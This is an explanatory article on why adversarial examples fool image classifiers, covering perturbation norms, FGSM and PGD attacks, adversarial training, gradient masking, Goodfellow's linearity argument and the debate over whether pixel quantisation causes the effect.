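# Why adversarial examples exist: Goodfellow's linear explanation, the pixel-precision argument and the rival accounts

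## What adversarial examples are and how they are measured

An adversarial example is an input altered by a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The input is usually a photograph, and the model is usually an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. The classifier labels the original photograph correctly, but when an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, it gives the picture a different label, often with high confidence. Most of the research concerns neural networks, which pass their input through layers of simple numerical units, but much simpler classifiers have the same weakness.

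*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) credits the discovery of adversarial examples to two independent groups. Battista Biggio and colleagues treated them as a security question and showed how to evade both neural networks and support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found them in deep image classifiers and coined the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples exist. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes them to networks behaving too much like linear functions of very many inputs. Others have since looked for the cause in the data, in geometry, in the training procedure or in the way networks store what they learn. The competing accounts rely on the same few measurements.

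### An image as a list of numbers

A digital image is a grid of pixels. A grey pixel holds one brightness value, and a colour pixel holds three, for red, green and blue. Common file formats store each value in 8 bits, which allows 2⁸ = 256 levels, from 0 to 255. Software usually divides each value by 255 before the network processes it, so values run from 0 to 1 and neighbouring levels are 1/255, or about 0.004, apart. This gap is the quantisation step. The network does arithmetic on real numbers, so it can take an input of exactly 0.5, which an 8-bit file can't store because it would need level 127.5.

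The network receives the picture as one long list of numbers. A 28×28 grey image, the format of the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, has 784 entries. CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour pictures in ten classes such as horse, ship and truck, uses 32×32 images with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 entries. Photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection, are customarily input as 224×224 colour images, which have 150,528 entries. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per entry, so the distance between two images of the same size can be measured.

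### How large a change is

The original list is x, and the perturbation η is the list of changes that the attacker adds, so the adversarial example is x + η. Two common measures of the size of η are the max norm and the 2-norm. The max norm is the largest change to any single entry, and ε denotes the limit that an attacker must respect. The 2-norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

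The max norm and the 2-norm can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. If an attacker shifts every one of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, or eight storage levels, the change has a max norm of 0.031 and a 2-norm of about 1.74. If the attacker instead changes one value from 0 to 1 and leaves the rest alone, both norms are 1. The second change is therefore about 32 times larger than the first by the max norm, but smaller by the 2-norm.

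The most common choice for CIFAR-10 is the max norm with ε = 8/255, according to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026). Neither norm is a model of how people see. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) chose their limit to capture perceptual similarity between images and left more comprehensive notions of similarity to future research. Nine years later the max norm is still the convention, mainly because it is easy to state and compute with.

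### How attackers find the change

Random changes of this size seldom fool a network, so an attacker needs to know which pixels to change and in which direction. Ordinary training uses a loss, a number that grows as the network's answers get worse, and takes derivatives of that loss with respect to the network's internal settings. An attacker can instead keep the settings fixed and take derivatives with respect to the pixels. The result is the input gradient, which has one number for each entry of the image, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that entry changes. If the number for some red value is +2, then raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02.

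The cheapest attack, Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε per entry in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

x₍ₜ₊₁₎ = Π [ x₍ₜ₎ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x₍ₜ₎, y)) ]

Here L is the loss, θ the network's settings, y the correct label and α the step size. Π is the projection, which moves any entry more than ε from its original value back to the limit. For example, if a pixel value is stored as 100, with ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, four upward steps bring it to 108. A fifth would bring it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108.

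PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because the loss can have many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other attack that uses only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that there might be isolated higher peaks that a gradient-based search would not reach.

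### Training against attacks, and scoring the result

Adversarial training turns the attack into a source of training data. Mądry and colleagues write it as a contest between two optimisers:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over allowed η of L(θ, x + η, y) ]

The inner part is the attack and the outer part is the training. Given a picture of a cat, PGD searches for a nearby version that the current network labels "dog". The training program then adjusts the settings so that the altered picture comes out as "cat", and repeats the attack on the adjusted network. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the computation for a training iteration with a ten-step attack at nine times that of a normal one. The training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared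 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers with undefended ones of the same or a similar design and found the defended ones 7.6 percentage points less accurate on average.

The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack at a stated perturbation size. If a network gets 94 of 100 images right and an attacker with ε = 8/255 can make it misclassify 20 of those, its robust accuracy at 8/255 is 74%. An image should count only if no allowed perturbation changes its label, but nobody can try them all. Salvatore and colleagues point out that a measured value is an upper bound, because a stronger attack may succeed where the known ones failed. For some networks, a mathematical proof also gives a lower bound. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, lists a small five-layer network with 32.64% robust accuracy under attack and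 32.24% provable, so the true figure is known to within half a point. The tradeoff is that the network classifies only 44.73% of unperturbed images correctly.

For most defences no such proof is available, and the upper bound can be far too high. The most common reason is gradient masking, where the model appears robust because the attack cannot obtain useful gradients. For example, a defender might round every pixel to one of sixteen levels before the network receives it. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value where it was, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to move in. Larger changes within the limit can still push pixels over the rounding thresholds, and the network behind the rounding step is unchanged. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, get around such steps by computing the gradient as if the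 steps did nothing. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks broke six of those seven completely and one partially. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the other two.

Athalye and colleagues also list signs of gradient masking. One is that a one-step attack beats a many-step one. Another is that random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed. A third is that an attack with no limit on the perturbation sometimes fails, even though it could replace the whole picture.

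To keep scores comparable, RobustBench runs the same set of four attacks, called AutoAttack, on every entry. Only some of these attacks use gradients. RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which researchers design against one particular defence, and records the lowest accuracy anyone has obtained for each entry. On its CIFAR-10 table, with ε = 8/255, an ordinary undefended network classifies 94.78% of clean test images correctly and 0.0% under attack. The network from Mądry and colleagues classifies 44.04% correctly under attack. The highest accuracy under attack is 73.71%, achieved by a network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained with 300 million additional synthetic images and published in 2024. That network classifies 93.68% of clean images correctly.

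Bunzel gives a higher figure, 75.28%, for MeanSparse, a modified version of the same network. That is its AutoAttack score, but an adaptive attack reduced it to 73.10%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks the network by Bartoldson and colleagues first. An attacker can defeat the best available network on roughly one image in four when the images are 32×32 pixels and belong to ten classes.

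### The facts to be explained

Before PGD was available, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation that would produce a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel value within its legal range. They used a general-purpose optimisation method that was slow but reliable, and it succeeded on every image they tried. On ImageNet, people could not distinguish the altered pictures from the originals by eye. Any explanation of adversarial examples therefore has to account for why such small perturbations work and why they exist for practically every correctly classified picture.

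Random noise does far less harm than an adversarial perturbation of the same size. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel by an independent random amount, to handwritten digits. At a standard deviation of 0.06, about 15 storage levels, the classifiers misclassified roughly 2% of the images. Perturbations of the same overall size that the search had tailored to those classifiers caused errors on 100% of the images. A network can tolerate almost any change of a given size and still fail on a particular one, so the direction of the change matters far more than its size. The problem could go unnoticed for so long because ordinary test images and camera noise hardly ever contain the harmful directions.

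People were most surprised that many of the altered images also fooled networks that had not been used to make them. Some of these networks had a different number of layers or different starting values, and Szegedy and colleagues had even trained some on a separate part of the data. This effect, called transfer, is hard to explain as an accident of one training run.

Perturbations that fool ordinary networks generally don't change how people label an image, at least when they have time to look. But Bartoldson and colleagues ran a small study using very small images, perturbed at 8/255 to fool their own, much more robust network, and estimated that people agreed with the original label only about 90% of the time. In the other tenth, the attack had changed the picture enough that the original label no longer fit. "Imperceptible" therefore describes most adversarial examples of this size, but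 not all of them.

Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial inputs lie in "pockets" that have extremely low probability but are found everywhere, forming a set that is "dense (much like the rational numbers)". There is a rational number between any two real numbers, yet a number picked at random from an interval has probability zero of being rational. If adversarial inputs were distributed this way, there would be some very close to every image, but they would almost never appear in a test set. This would explain why adversarial perturbations can be so small, why adversarial examples are so abundant and why random noise is harmless.

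Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, show that a classifier can have exactly this defect. Theirs sorts numbers into positive and negative, and is right for every irrational number and wrong for every rational one. It is perfect on randomly drawn test numbers, yet each of them has an adversarial example arbitrarily close to it. They object that nobody has explained why training would produce such a classifier. The analogy also cannot hold literally for standard networks, because their scores vary continuously with the input. If a wrong class has clearly the highest score at some point, it also has the highest score in a small region around that point. That region has nonzero volume, so random sampling can hit it, however rarely.

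Szegedy and colleagues made a second, more concrete suggestion in the same work. They calculated the most that each layer of a network could amplify a change in its input and multiplied these factors together. The products were large, so a tiny perturbation could in principle grow into a big difference at the output. But a large bound doesn't show that this happens, and Brau and colleagues note that multiplying layer by layer typically gives a very pessimistic estimate, because it assumes the worst case at every layer at once. Neither suggestion explains why two networks with different layers and different training data should fail on the same altered image.

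## Goodfellow's linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks behave almost linearly, and a linear function of very many inputs can change a lot when each input changes a little. Researchers had first attributed adversarial examples to the networks' extreme nonlinearity, perhaps made worse by overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data.

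Goodfellow's explanation starts from the precision of stored images. If two images differ by less than the quantisation step of 1/255 at every pixel, a classifier should treat them the same way. The arithmetic that follows works for any limit ε, not only 1/255.

### Many small changes that add up

A linear classifier multiplies each of its n inputs by a fixed weight and adds the products. With two classes, a positive total means one class and a negative total means the other. Researchers call the total the activation and write it wᵀx, where w is the list of weights and x is the image. An attacker who adds a perturbation η changes it to

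wᵀ(x + η) = wᵀx + wᵀη

The attacker wants wᵀη to be as large as possible, but may not change any input by more than ε. Each input contributes its own term wᵢηᵢ, so the attacker can choose the changes one at a time, raising the input by ε where the weight is positive and lowering it by ε where the weight is negative. Every term then equals ε|wᵢ|. In symbols, the best perturbation is η = ε · sign(w), and the activation grows by

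wᵀη = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

where m is the average absolute weight. The largest change to any one input is still ε, however many inputs there are. But the effect on the activation grows in proportion to n, provided that m stays the same.

For an ImageNet photograph, n is 150,528. Suppose that m is 0.01 and that the attacker may change each value by one storage level, so ε = 1/255. Each change moves the activation by only about 0.00004 on average, but together they move it by about 5.9. In logistic regression, which turns the activation into a probability through an S-shaped curve, a shift of that size can raise the probability of a class from 5% (an activation of −2.95) to 95% (an activation of +2.95). With the same m and ε, the activation for a handwritten digit of 784 pixels would move by only 0.03.

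If a coin toss instead decides whether each value goes up or down, most of the contributions cancel. The average effect is zero, and if every weight has size 0.01, the standard deviation is εm√n, or about 0.015. The aligned perturbation's effect is √n times that, or about 388 times as large, although both perturbations change every pixel by the same amount. If the weights follow a bell curve, the ratio drops to about 310, which makes no practical difference. This explains why random noise is nearly harmless at sizes where an adversarial perturbation almost always works.

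Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a similar square-root rule for the 2-norm. To change a linear classifier's answer, noise in a random direction typically has to be about √n times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation. The rule also holds for a nonlinear classifier if its decision boundary, the surface between classes, is nearly flat close to the image. They tested this on two ImageNet networks by restricting the attacker to a random set of directions. With a hundredth as many directions as the image has dimensions, the rule predicts that the perturbation must be √100 = 10 times as long as without the restriction. The measured lengths averaged 4% above the prediction. This is good evidence that the networks' boundaries are close to flat near real images. It is weaker evidence that their scores are linear, because a strongly curved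 function can also have a flat boundary. The cube of a linear function, for example, is curved but is zero in exactly the same places as the linear function.

Goodfellow and colleagues compare the effect to "accidental steganography". Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking picture. A linear classifier responds to the signal that lines up best with its weights, even if the picture contains far stronger signals. Static that a person would barely notice, if at all, can therefore outweigh the rest of the photograph in the sum that decides the class.

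A growth of 5.9 matters only if the activation was smaller than that to begin with. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, give the exact condition, which for the max norm is

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) ≥ |wᵀx|

In the example, an attacker could flip the classification of any image with an activation between −5.9 and 5.9, but not of one with an activation of 50. Researchers disagree about whether typical activations grow with image size as fast as the change an attacker can make to the activation.

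Vilucchio and colleagues also address the worry that a perturbation might really change what the image shows. They assume that the true class also follows a linear rule, with its own weights, and allow only perturbations that leave the true score unchanged. The attacker can then exploit only the part of the learned weights that doesn't line up with the true ones. In an idealised model with bell-curve inputs and partly random learned weights, the chance that a successful perturbation of this kind exists approaches 100% as the number of inputs grows, unless the two sets of weights line up perfectly. With enough inputs, even small errors in the learned weights make an attack possible.

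### From linear classifiers to deep networks

Goodfellow and colleagues point out that engineers deliberately keep deep networks close to linear because this makes them easier to train. The networks are not completely linear, or all their layers would collapse into a single weighted sum. The most common unit, the ReLU, passes positive values on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. LSTM units, designed for sequences such as text, carry their memory from one step to the next largely by addition. Even the older sigmoid units work best when most of them stay on the nearly straight middle part of their S-shaped curve.

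If a network is close to linear near an image, an attack designed for linear functions should also work on the network. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore replace the loss with its linear approximation:

L(θ, x + η, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + ηᵀ∇ₓL(θ, x, y)

The input gradient ∇ₓL now has the role that the weights had before, so the same reasoning gives the best perturbation:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

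The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes each pixel by ε in the direction of the sign of its loss gradient. For example, if three pixels have gradients of +2, −0.5 and +0.1 and ε is 0.01, FGSM changes them by +0.01, −0.01 and +0.01, and the loss should rise by about 0.026. The third pixel contributes little to the rise, but changing it doesn't increase the perturbation's max norm, which is the size of the largest change to any pixel. The attack needs only one gradient computation per image.

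Logistic regression is the cleanest test, because FGSM gives exactly the most damaging perturbation for this model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate on the test images was 1.6%, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised it to 99%. The attack reduces every image's margin by the same amount, 0.25 times the sum of the absolute weights, so 99% of the images must have had a smaller margin than that. People cannot recognise any connection between the perturbation and the difference between a 3 and a 7. An ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the brightness range, far more than one storage level, but the researchers consider it fair for MNIST because each pixel essentially records ink or no ink and people can still read the altered digits easily.

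At the same ε, softmax regression, the ten-class version of logistic regression, misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 79.3%. A deep maxout network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, misclassified 87.15% of the altered images at ε = 0.1 and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. The researchers had rescaled those images so that pixel values had a standard deviation of about 0.5, so ε was about a fifth of a standard deviation. On ImageNet, they fooled GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, with a perturbed photograph of a panda at ε = 0.007, which is about one storage level on that network's input scale.

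On the digits, the linear classifier had a higher error rate than the deep network, which is evidence against the idea that depth and nonlinearity cause the problem. The success of FGSM against deep networks is weaker evidence for the linear explanation than it looks, because a step along the sign of the gradient also raises the loss of a moderately curved function, as long as the function doesn't bend back within the step. Goodfellow and colleagues report that another fast method, rotating the image vector by a small angle towards the gradient, also worked reliably, so the attack does not depend on the exact form of the step.

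Goodfellow and colleagues also looked at the shape of the function directly. They moved an image of a 4 forwards and backwards along the FGSM direction and recorded the maxout network's logits, the ten class scores that it converts into probabilities. Plotted against ε, the logits formed nearly straight stretches, and wrong classes stayed in the lead over a wide range of ε. This counts against the suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial inputs lie in tiny "pockets". If they did, a slightly longer step should usually land on a correctly classified image again. The plot is weaker support for linearity. A maxout network consists of linear pieces along any line by construction, so only the length of the pieces and the sharpness of the bends are informative. The plot also shows only one image and one network.

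### Training on the attack, and on noise

A linear classifier has the same slope everywhere, so it can't keep its output constant around each training image and still give different outputs for different images. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a network with a hidden layer can do both if the layer has enough units, so they think it is misguided to single out deep networks for criticism. Ordinary training doesn't require the network to learn such a function. To train for one, they used adversarial training, which averages the loss on the clean image and the loss on its FGSM version.

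For logistic regression they could write down the effect of this training exactly. Let y be +1 or −1 for the two classes, b a constant that the classifier adds to its activation, and ζ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ). The ordinary loss on an image is ζ(−y(wᵀx + b)), and the worst-case loss is

ζ(ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) − y(wᵀx + b))

The training therefore reduces the sum of the absolute weights, which measures the attacker's power. L1 weight decay, a standard technique, also penalises this sum, but its penalty remains after the classifier is safely correct, whereas the worst-case loss fades out. Weight decay also overestimates the damage an attacker can do to a deep network. Adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but when the researchers applied L1 weight decay to the first layer of a maxout network, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too strong and left the training error above 5%.

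For the maxout network, adversarial training cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also improved accuracy on clean digits. A larger network with 1,600 units per layer averaged 0.782% error over five runs, compared with 1.14% without adversarial training. Average confidence on misclassified examples was still high, at 81.4%.

As a control, the researchers trained maxout networks on randomly perturbed digits. The error rate on FGSM examples was 86.2% when they added or subtracted ε at random for each pixel, and 90.4% when they drew each change evenly from the range −ε to ε. The √n calculation predicts this. With 784 pixels, a random pattern of ±ε typically has about 1/28 of the effect of an aligned one, so training on it rarely gives the network a hard case. The controls also rule out the possibility that any extra variety in the training images would have made the networks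 resistant to FGSM examples.

The 17.9% figure covers only one-step attacks. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples still fail against attacks that take many steps, as Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) note in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*. De Alfaro (2018) writes in *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks* that such a network learns to associate the particular FGSM examples with the images they came from, an effect known as label leaking. If one large step fails where several small ones succeed, the loss can't be close to linear over that distance. Training therefore removed much of the linear behaviour without removing the adversarial examples, which is hard to explain by linearity alone.

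### Tests of other explanations

Goodfellow and colleagues tested two competing ideas, again at ε = 0.25. One was that classifiers fail because they learn only to separate classes and never learn what real images look like. A generative model does learn this, because its training includes modelling the images themselves. They chose the MP-DBM, a type of Boltzmann machine that can classify digits without a separate classifier on top, so any failure would come from the generative model itself. Its error rate was 0.88% on clean digits and 97.5% on adversarial ones. Being generative is therefore not enough to make a model resistant, but the researchers leave open that another kind of generative training might help.

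The other idea was that each network has its own quirks, which would cancel out in an average over many networks. Goodfellow and his colleagues trained twelve maxout networks with different random seeds and combined them. When they aimed the attack at the whole group, the error rate was 91.1%. When they aimed it at only one member, the group's error rate was still 87.9%. This fits the linear view easily, because the average of several linear functions is also linear, and its weights are small only if the members' weights disagree. The experiment is strong evidence against independent quirks, but it doesn't show that linearity is the cause, since any flaw that all twelve networks share would produce the same result.

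Another experiment used a shallow radial basis function (RBF) network, which is not built from linear units. An RBF unit compares the image with a stored template and responds strongly only when the two are close, whereas a linear unit's response keeps growing in one direction. FGSM examples gave the network an error rate of 55.4%, but its average confidence on the misclassified examples was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean test images. Goodfellow and colleagues call such networks "naturally immune" because they have low confidence in their mistakes on adversarial examples. This standard is more lenient than robust accuracy, since the network still misclassified more than half the examples. The measured error rate may also be too low because of gradient masking, as an RBF unit's response is almost flat far from its template and gives FGSM little gradient to use.

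The low confidence is still informative, and the researchers found the same pattern with inputs that contained no digit. They fed 10,000 images of random noise to several classifiers and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 50%. The maxout network made errors on 98.35% of the images, softmax regression on 59.8% and the RBF network on none. The linear explanation predicts this, because linear functions take their most extreme values far from the training data. But part of the effect comes from the network's last step, a softmax layer that forces the ten probabilities to add up to 100%. When the researchers let each class have an independent probability, the maxout network's error rate dropped to 68%.

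### Easy to train, easy to fool

Goodfellow and colleagues tried building deep networks from RBF units and from other units that respond to the square of their input. Every model that was nonlinear enough to resist the attack had a high error rate even on its training data. An RBF unit far from its template has almost no gradient, so the training algorithm has little information about which way to adjust it. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that "models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb", and hoped that better optimisation methods would remove the tradeoff.

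De Alfaro took up the suggestion with a variant of the RBF unit that responds only to the input that differs most from the template, after scaling. Only one input determines the response at any point, so small changes can't add up across inputs, however many there are. On MNIST, ordinary gradient descent produced networks with at most about 85% accuracy, which fits the claim that resistant networks are hard to train. De Alfaro then trained with artificial gradients that are larger than the true ones in the flat regions, and accuracy rose to about 97%, compared with 98.6% for a ReLU network. Attacks that reduced ReLU networks to below 2% accuracy left the new networks above 90%. This suggests that the difficulty came from the training method, although the experiments covered only small networks on handwritten digits.

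Scores like these can mislead, because the flat regions that hamper training can also cause gradient masking. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, trained highly nonlinear networks whose units mostly operate in the flat part of their response curve, and reported record robustness on MNIST without adversarial training. Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, found that the attacks had failed only because the gradients were too small for the computer's arithmetic. After they stabilised the gradient estimates, the attacks succeeded. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) used nonlinear units more modestly, placing RBF units in the last layer of a deep network so that it could reject an input instead of choosing a class. This made the network resistant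 to several attacks. The method relies on the low confidence that Goodfellow and colleagues had observed, and does not require the network to classify altered images correctly.

More recent work suggests that making a network's units more nonlinear improves robustness only up to a point. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, used smooth relatives of the ReLU with an adjustable bend and measured the sharpness of the bend by the largest second derivative. They trained CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks adversarially and attacked them with AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. Robust accuracy rose as the bend became sharper, peaked at values between 4 and 10, and then fell. The pattern held for two network designs and three versions of adversarial training, although the researchers were limited to one training run per setting. At the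 low end, the units are almost straight over much of their working range, so the initial rise agrees with the 2014 argument. At the high end, they approach the sharp-cornered ReLU. Yu and colleagues attribute the decline there to optimisation. They argue that sharp bends lead training to solutions where the loss changes abruptly with the network's parameters, and earlier work links such solutions to poorer robustness on new images.

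### Enough to produce them, but not shown to be the cause

The derivation shows that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to produce adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues also claimed that this behaviour is the primary reason real networks are vulnerable. This is true only if real networks are close enough to linear over the distance an attack covers, and become much less vulnerable when they are not close to linear.

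Petersen and Zech's *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2025) gives one precise meaning of "close enough" for ReLU networks. A two-class ReLU network is exactly linear in a region around almost every image. The size of its output divided by the length of its input gradient is the distance to the point where the output would change sign if the network stayed linear. If the linear region extends beyond that distance in every direction, and the true class doesn't change on the way, a step along the gradient is certain to produce an adversarial example.

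Real networks don't seem to be exactly linear between an image and its FGSM version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) calculates exactly where networks bend along this path. The image and its FGSM version lay in different linear regions, and there were more bends along the FGSM direction than along random ones. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation. The finding does falsify the strict version, which requires exact linearity along the whole path. But FGSM only needs the path to be nearly straight, and a path with many shallow bends can still be.

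Bubeck and colleagues proved that this looser kind of linearity occurs in two-layer networks with random weights. For an input of length √d, where d is the number of values in the input, the output and the length of its gradient are typically both around 1. The gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d. A step of roughly constant length along the gradient can therefore flip the sign of the output, and that step becomes tiny relative to the input as d grows. They describe their theorems as "a theoretical confirmation of the hypothesis" of 2014. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to networks with more layers. It also points out that the linear account can explain why FGSM finds adversarial examples so easily, while general geometric arguments can explain only why they are everywhere.

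*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) extends the proofs to convolutional networks, the standard type for images in 2014. A single gradient step flips the output with a probability of at least 95%. For typical images, the step's length is about 1/√d of the image's length, where d is the number of input values, and this is essentially the smallest possible. With 150,528 input values, that is about 0.26%, multiplied by a constant that depends on the network's design. The proof requires a fixed number of layers and smooth units, so it doesn't cover ReLUs.

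All these theorems concern untrained networks. They show that common designs start out nearly linear at the relevant scale, and that adversarial examples don't require any peculiarity in the data. Training could change the linearity or the margins, and the theorems don't cover that.

The evidence on whether less linear networks are less vulnerable is mixed. The RBF experiments support the idea, but RBF networks also differ from ordinary ones in many other ways, including how well they learn. Mądry and colleagues showed that adversarial training with PGD makes ordinary networks much more resistant without replacing their units. Near-linear units therefore make fragile solutions easy to reach, but not unavoidable. Salvatore and colleagues note that Tanay and Griffin dispute even that linearity is a sufficient explanation. The derivation also takes the weights as given. If a linear classifier's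 weights matched the real difference between a 3 and a 7, it would still respond to many small changes, but those changes would add up to a faint 7 drawn over the 3. The signs of the weights in Goodfellow and colleagues' classifier instead formed a pattern that no person would connect with either digit, and linearity alone does not explain why training produced those weights.

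## Whether pixel quantisation causes adversarial examples

Goodfellow and colleagues open their argument with the limited precision of 8-bit images. They claim only that a sensible classifier should give the same answer for two images whose pixels differ by less than the storage precision. A popular reading also takes them to be explaining the cause of adversarial examples, which on this view exist because an attacker can use pixel values between the 256 storable levels. Experiments with rounded pixels are strong evidence against that explanation.

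### What the 2014 argument says about precision

Goodfellow and colleagues write that "it is not rational for the classifier to respond differently" to x and to x + η when every element of η is small enough for the camera or the file format to discard. They limit this claim to problems with well-separated classes. If the true border between two classes ran between two neighbouring images, a classifier would be right to change its answer there.

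Suppose a patch of sky has a brightness of 100.4, measured in storage levels, so the camera saves it as 100. A thin cloud clears, the brightness rises to 100.6, and the camera saves 101. The scene changed by a fifth of a level, but the file changed by a whole level because the brightness crossed a rounding threshold. A classifier that changes its answer when pixels move by one level may therefore be reacting to differences that the camera created. So it is reasonable to extend the standard to changes of exactly one level, the smallest change a stored image can contain.

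The rest of the derivation would be the same if pixels had unlimited precision. The theorems about random networks treat every input as a list of real numbers, so they prove that adversarial examples exist even when there are no gaps between possible input values. A University of Maryland theorem about arbitrary classifiers doesn't rely on limited pixel precision either.

### How many storage levels an attack uses

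If an attacker adds 0.4 of a level to a pixel stored as 100, saving the image rounds the resulting 100.4 back to 100. If every change is smaller than half a level, the saved file is identical to the original, so no classifier can tell the two apart. Such a perturbation can only fool a model that receives real numbers directly, as in a researcher's own program, and not a website that accepts uploaded photographs in an 8-bit format. A change of 0.6 is rounded to a full level. Some software cuts off the decimals instead of rounding, so 100.9 becomes 100 and 99.9 becomes 99. An increase of less than one level is then lost, while even a slight decrease becomes a full level.

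The best-known attacks change pixel values by more than half a level. The size of one level depends on how the software converts stored values to real numbers, and *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) lists three conversions in use. One divides the stored value by 255 and subtracts 0.5, so one level is 0.0039. Another stretches the values to the range from −1 to 1, so one level is 0.0078. The third only subtracts an average value, so one level is 1. The ε of 0.007 in the panda example is about one level on the second scale but nearly two on the first, so ε is hard to interpret without knowing the scale.

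Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 on MNIST, which is about 64 pixel levels. Storage precision can't justify a change that large, so the justification has to be that each pixel essentially records ink or no ink. They expect a classifier to cope with perturbations across a range of width 0.5. A blank pixel that rises from 0 to 0.25 is still closer to blank than to ink. They still call ε the "precision of our features" when they discuss these experiments, but they evidently mean how finely a pixel carries information about the digit, which can be much coarser than the file format.

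Training leaves almost every combination of storable pixel values untested, so an attacker has plenty of untested images to choose from without using the gaps between those values. If each of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet photograph can go down one level, stay the same or go up one level, the photograph has about 3 to the power of 150,528 storable neighbours. A training set of a million images contains practically none of them. This weakens the strongest argument for the gap reading, which is that training images contain only storable values, so training never tests the network on values between them.

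### What rounding does to attacks

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tested how small a perturbation can be if the attacker has to produce a valid image. Their attacks treat pixels as real numbers, search for a very small perturbation that gives a chosen wrong label, and then round every pixel to the nearest storable value. If rounding spoils the attack, a second search repairs it by changing one pixel value at a time, using only storable values, and this repair never failed. Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if it worked after rounding, and they succeeded on 100% of the images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

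On ImageNet, they report that they could give an image any label they wanted by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel. Their averages are slightly higher, though, for specific target labels. The largest change to any value averaged 0.004, or one level, when any wrong label would do. It averaged 0.006, or one and a half levels, for a randomly chosen label, and 0.01, or two and a half levels, for the least likely one. The lowest-bit claim therefore can't hold for every image and label. But if a network changes its answer when pixel values change by one level, it fails the 2014 standard in its strictest form, on images that any 8-bit file can store.

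Carlini and Wagner wrote that rounding would only "slightly degrade" an attack, but Bu and colleagues found that it often weakens attacks much more than that. They analysed 35 published methods for finding adversarial examples and concluded that 29 could be affected, because they search among real numbers and do not account for later rounding. Only one of the 35, the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats small FGSM steps, searched among storable images from the start. Bu and colleagues then ran 20 publicly available tools with their default settings, mostly on 100 ImageNet photographs or on MNIST digits. Rounding lowered the success rate of 14 tools, and for eight of those the rate fell by more than half.

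Quantisation cut the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's 2-norm attack, without the repair step, from 100% to 10%. The rate for DeepFool, which repeatedly steps towards the nearest class boundary as if the network were linear, fell from 100% to 23%. The search method that Szegedy and colleagues used to discover adversarial examples in deep networks fell from 100% to 77%. FGSM barely changed, from 98.61% to 98.58% on MNIST. Its default ε of 0.3 is 76.5 levels, and when Bu and colleagues set ε to 76 levels, this small drop disappeared.

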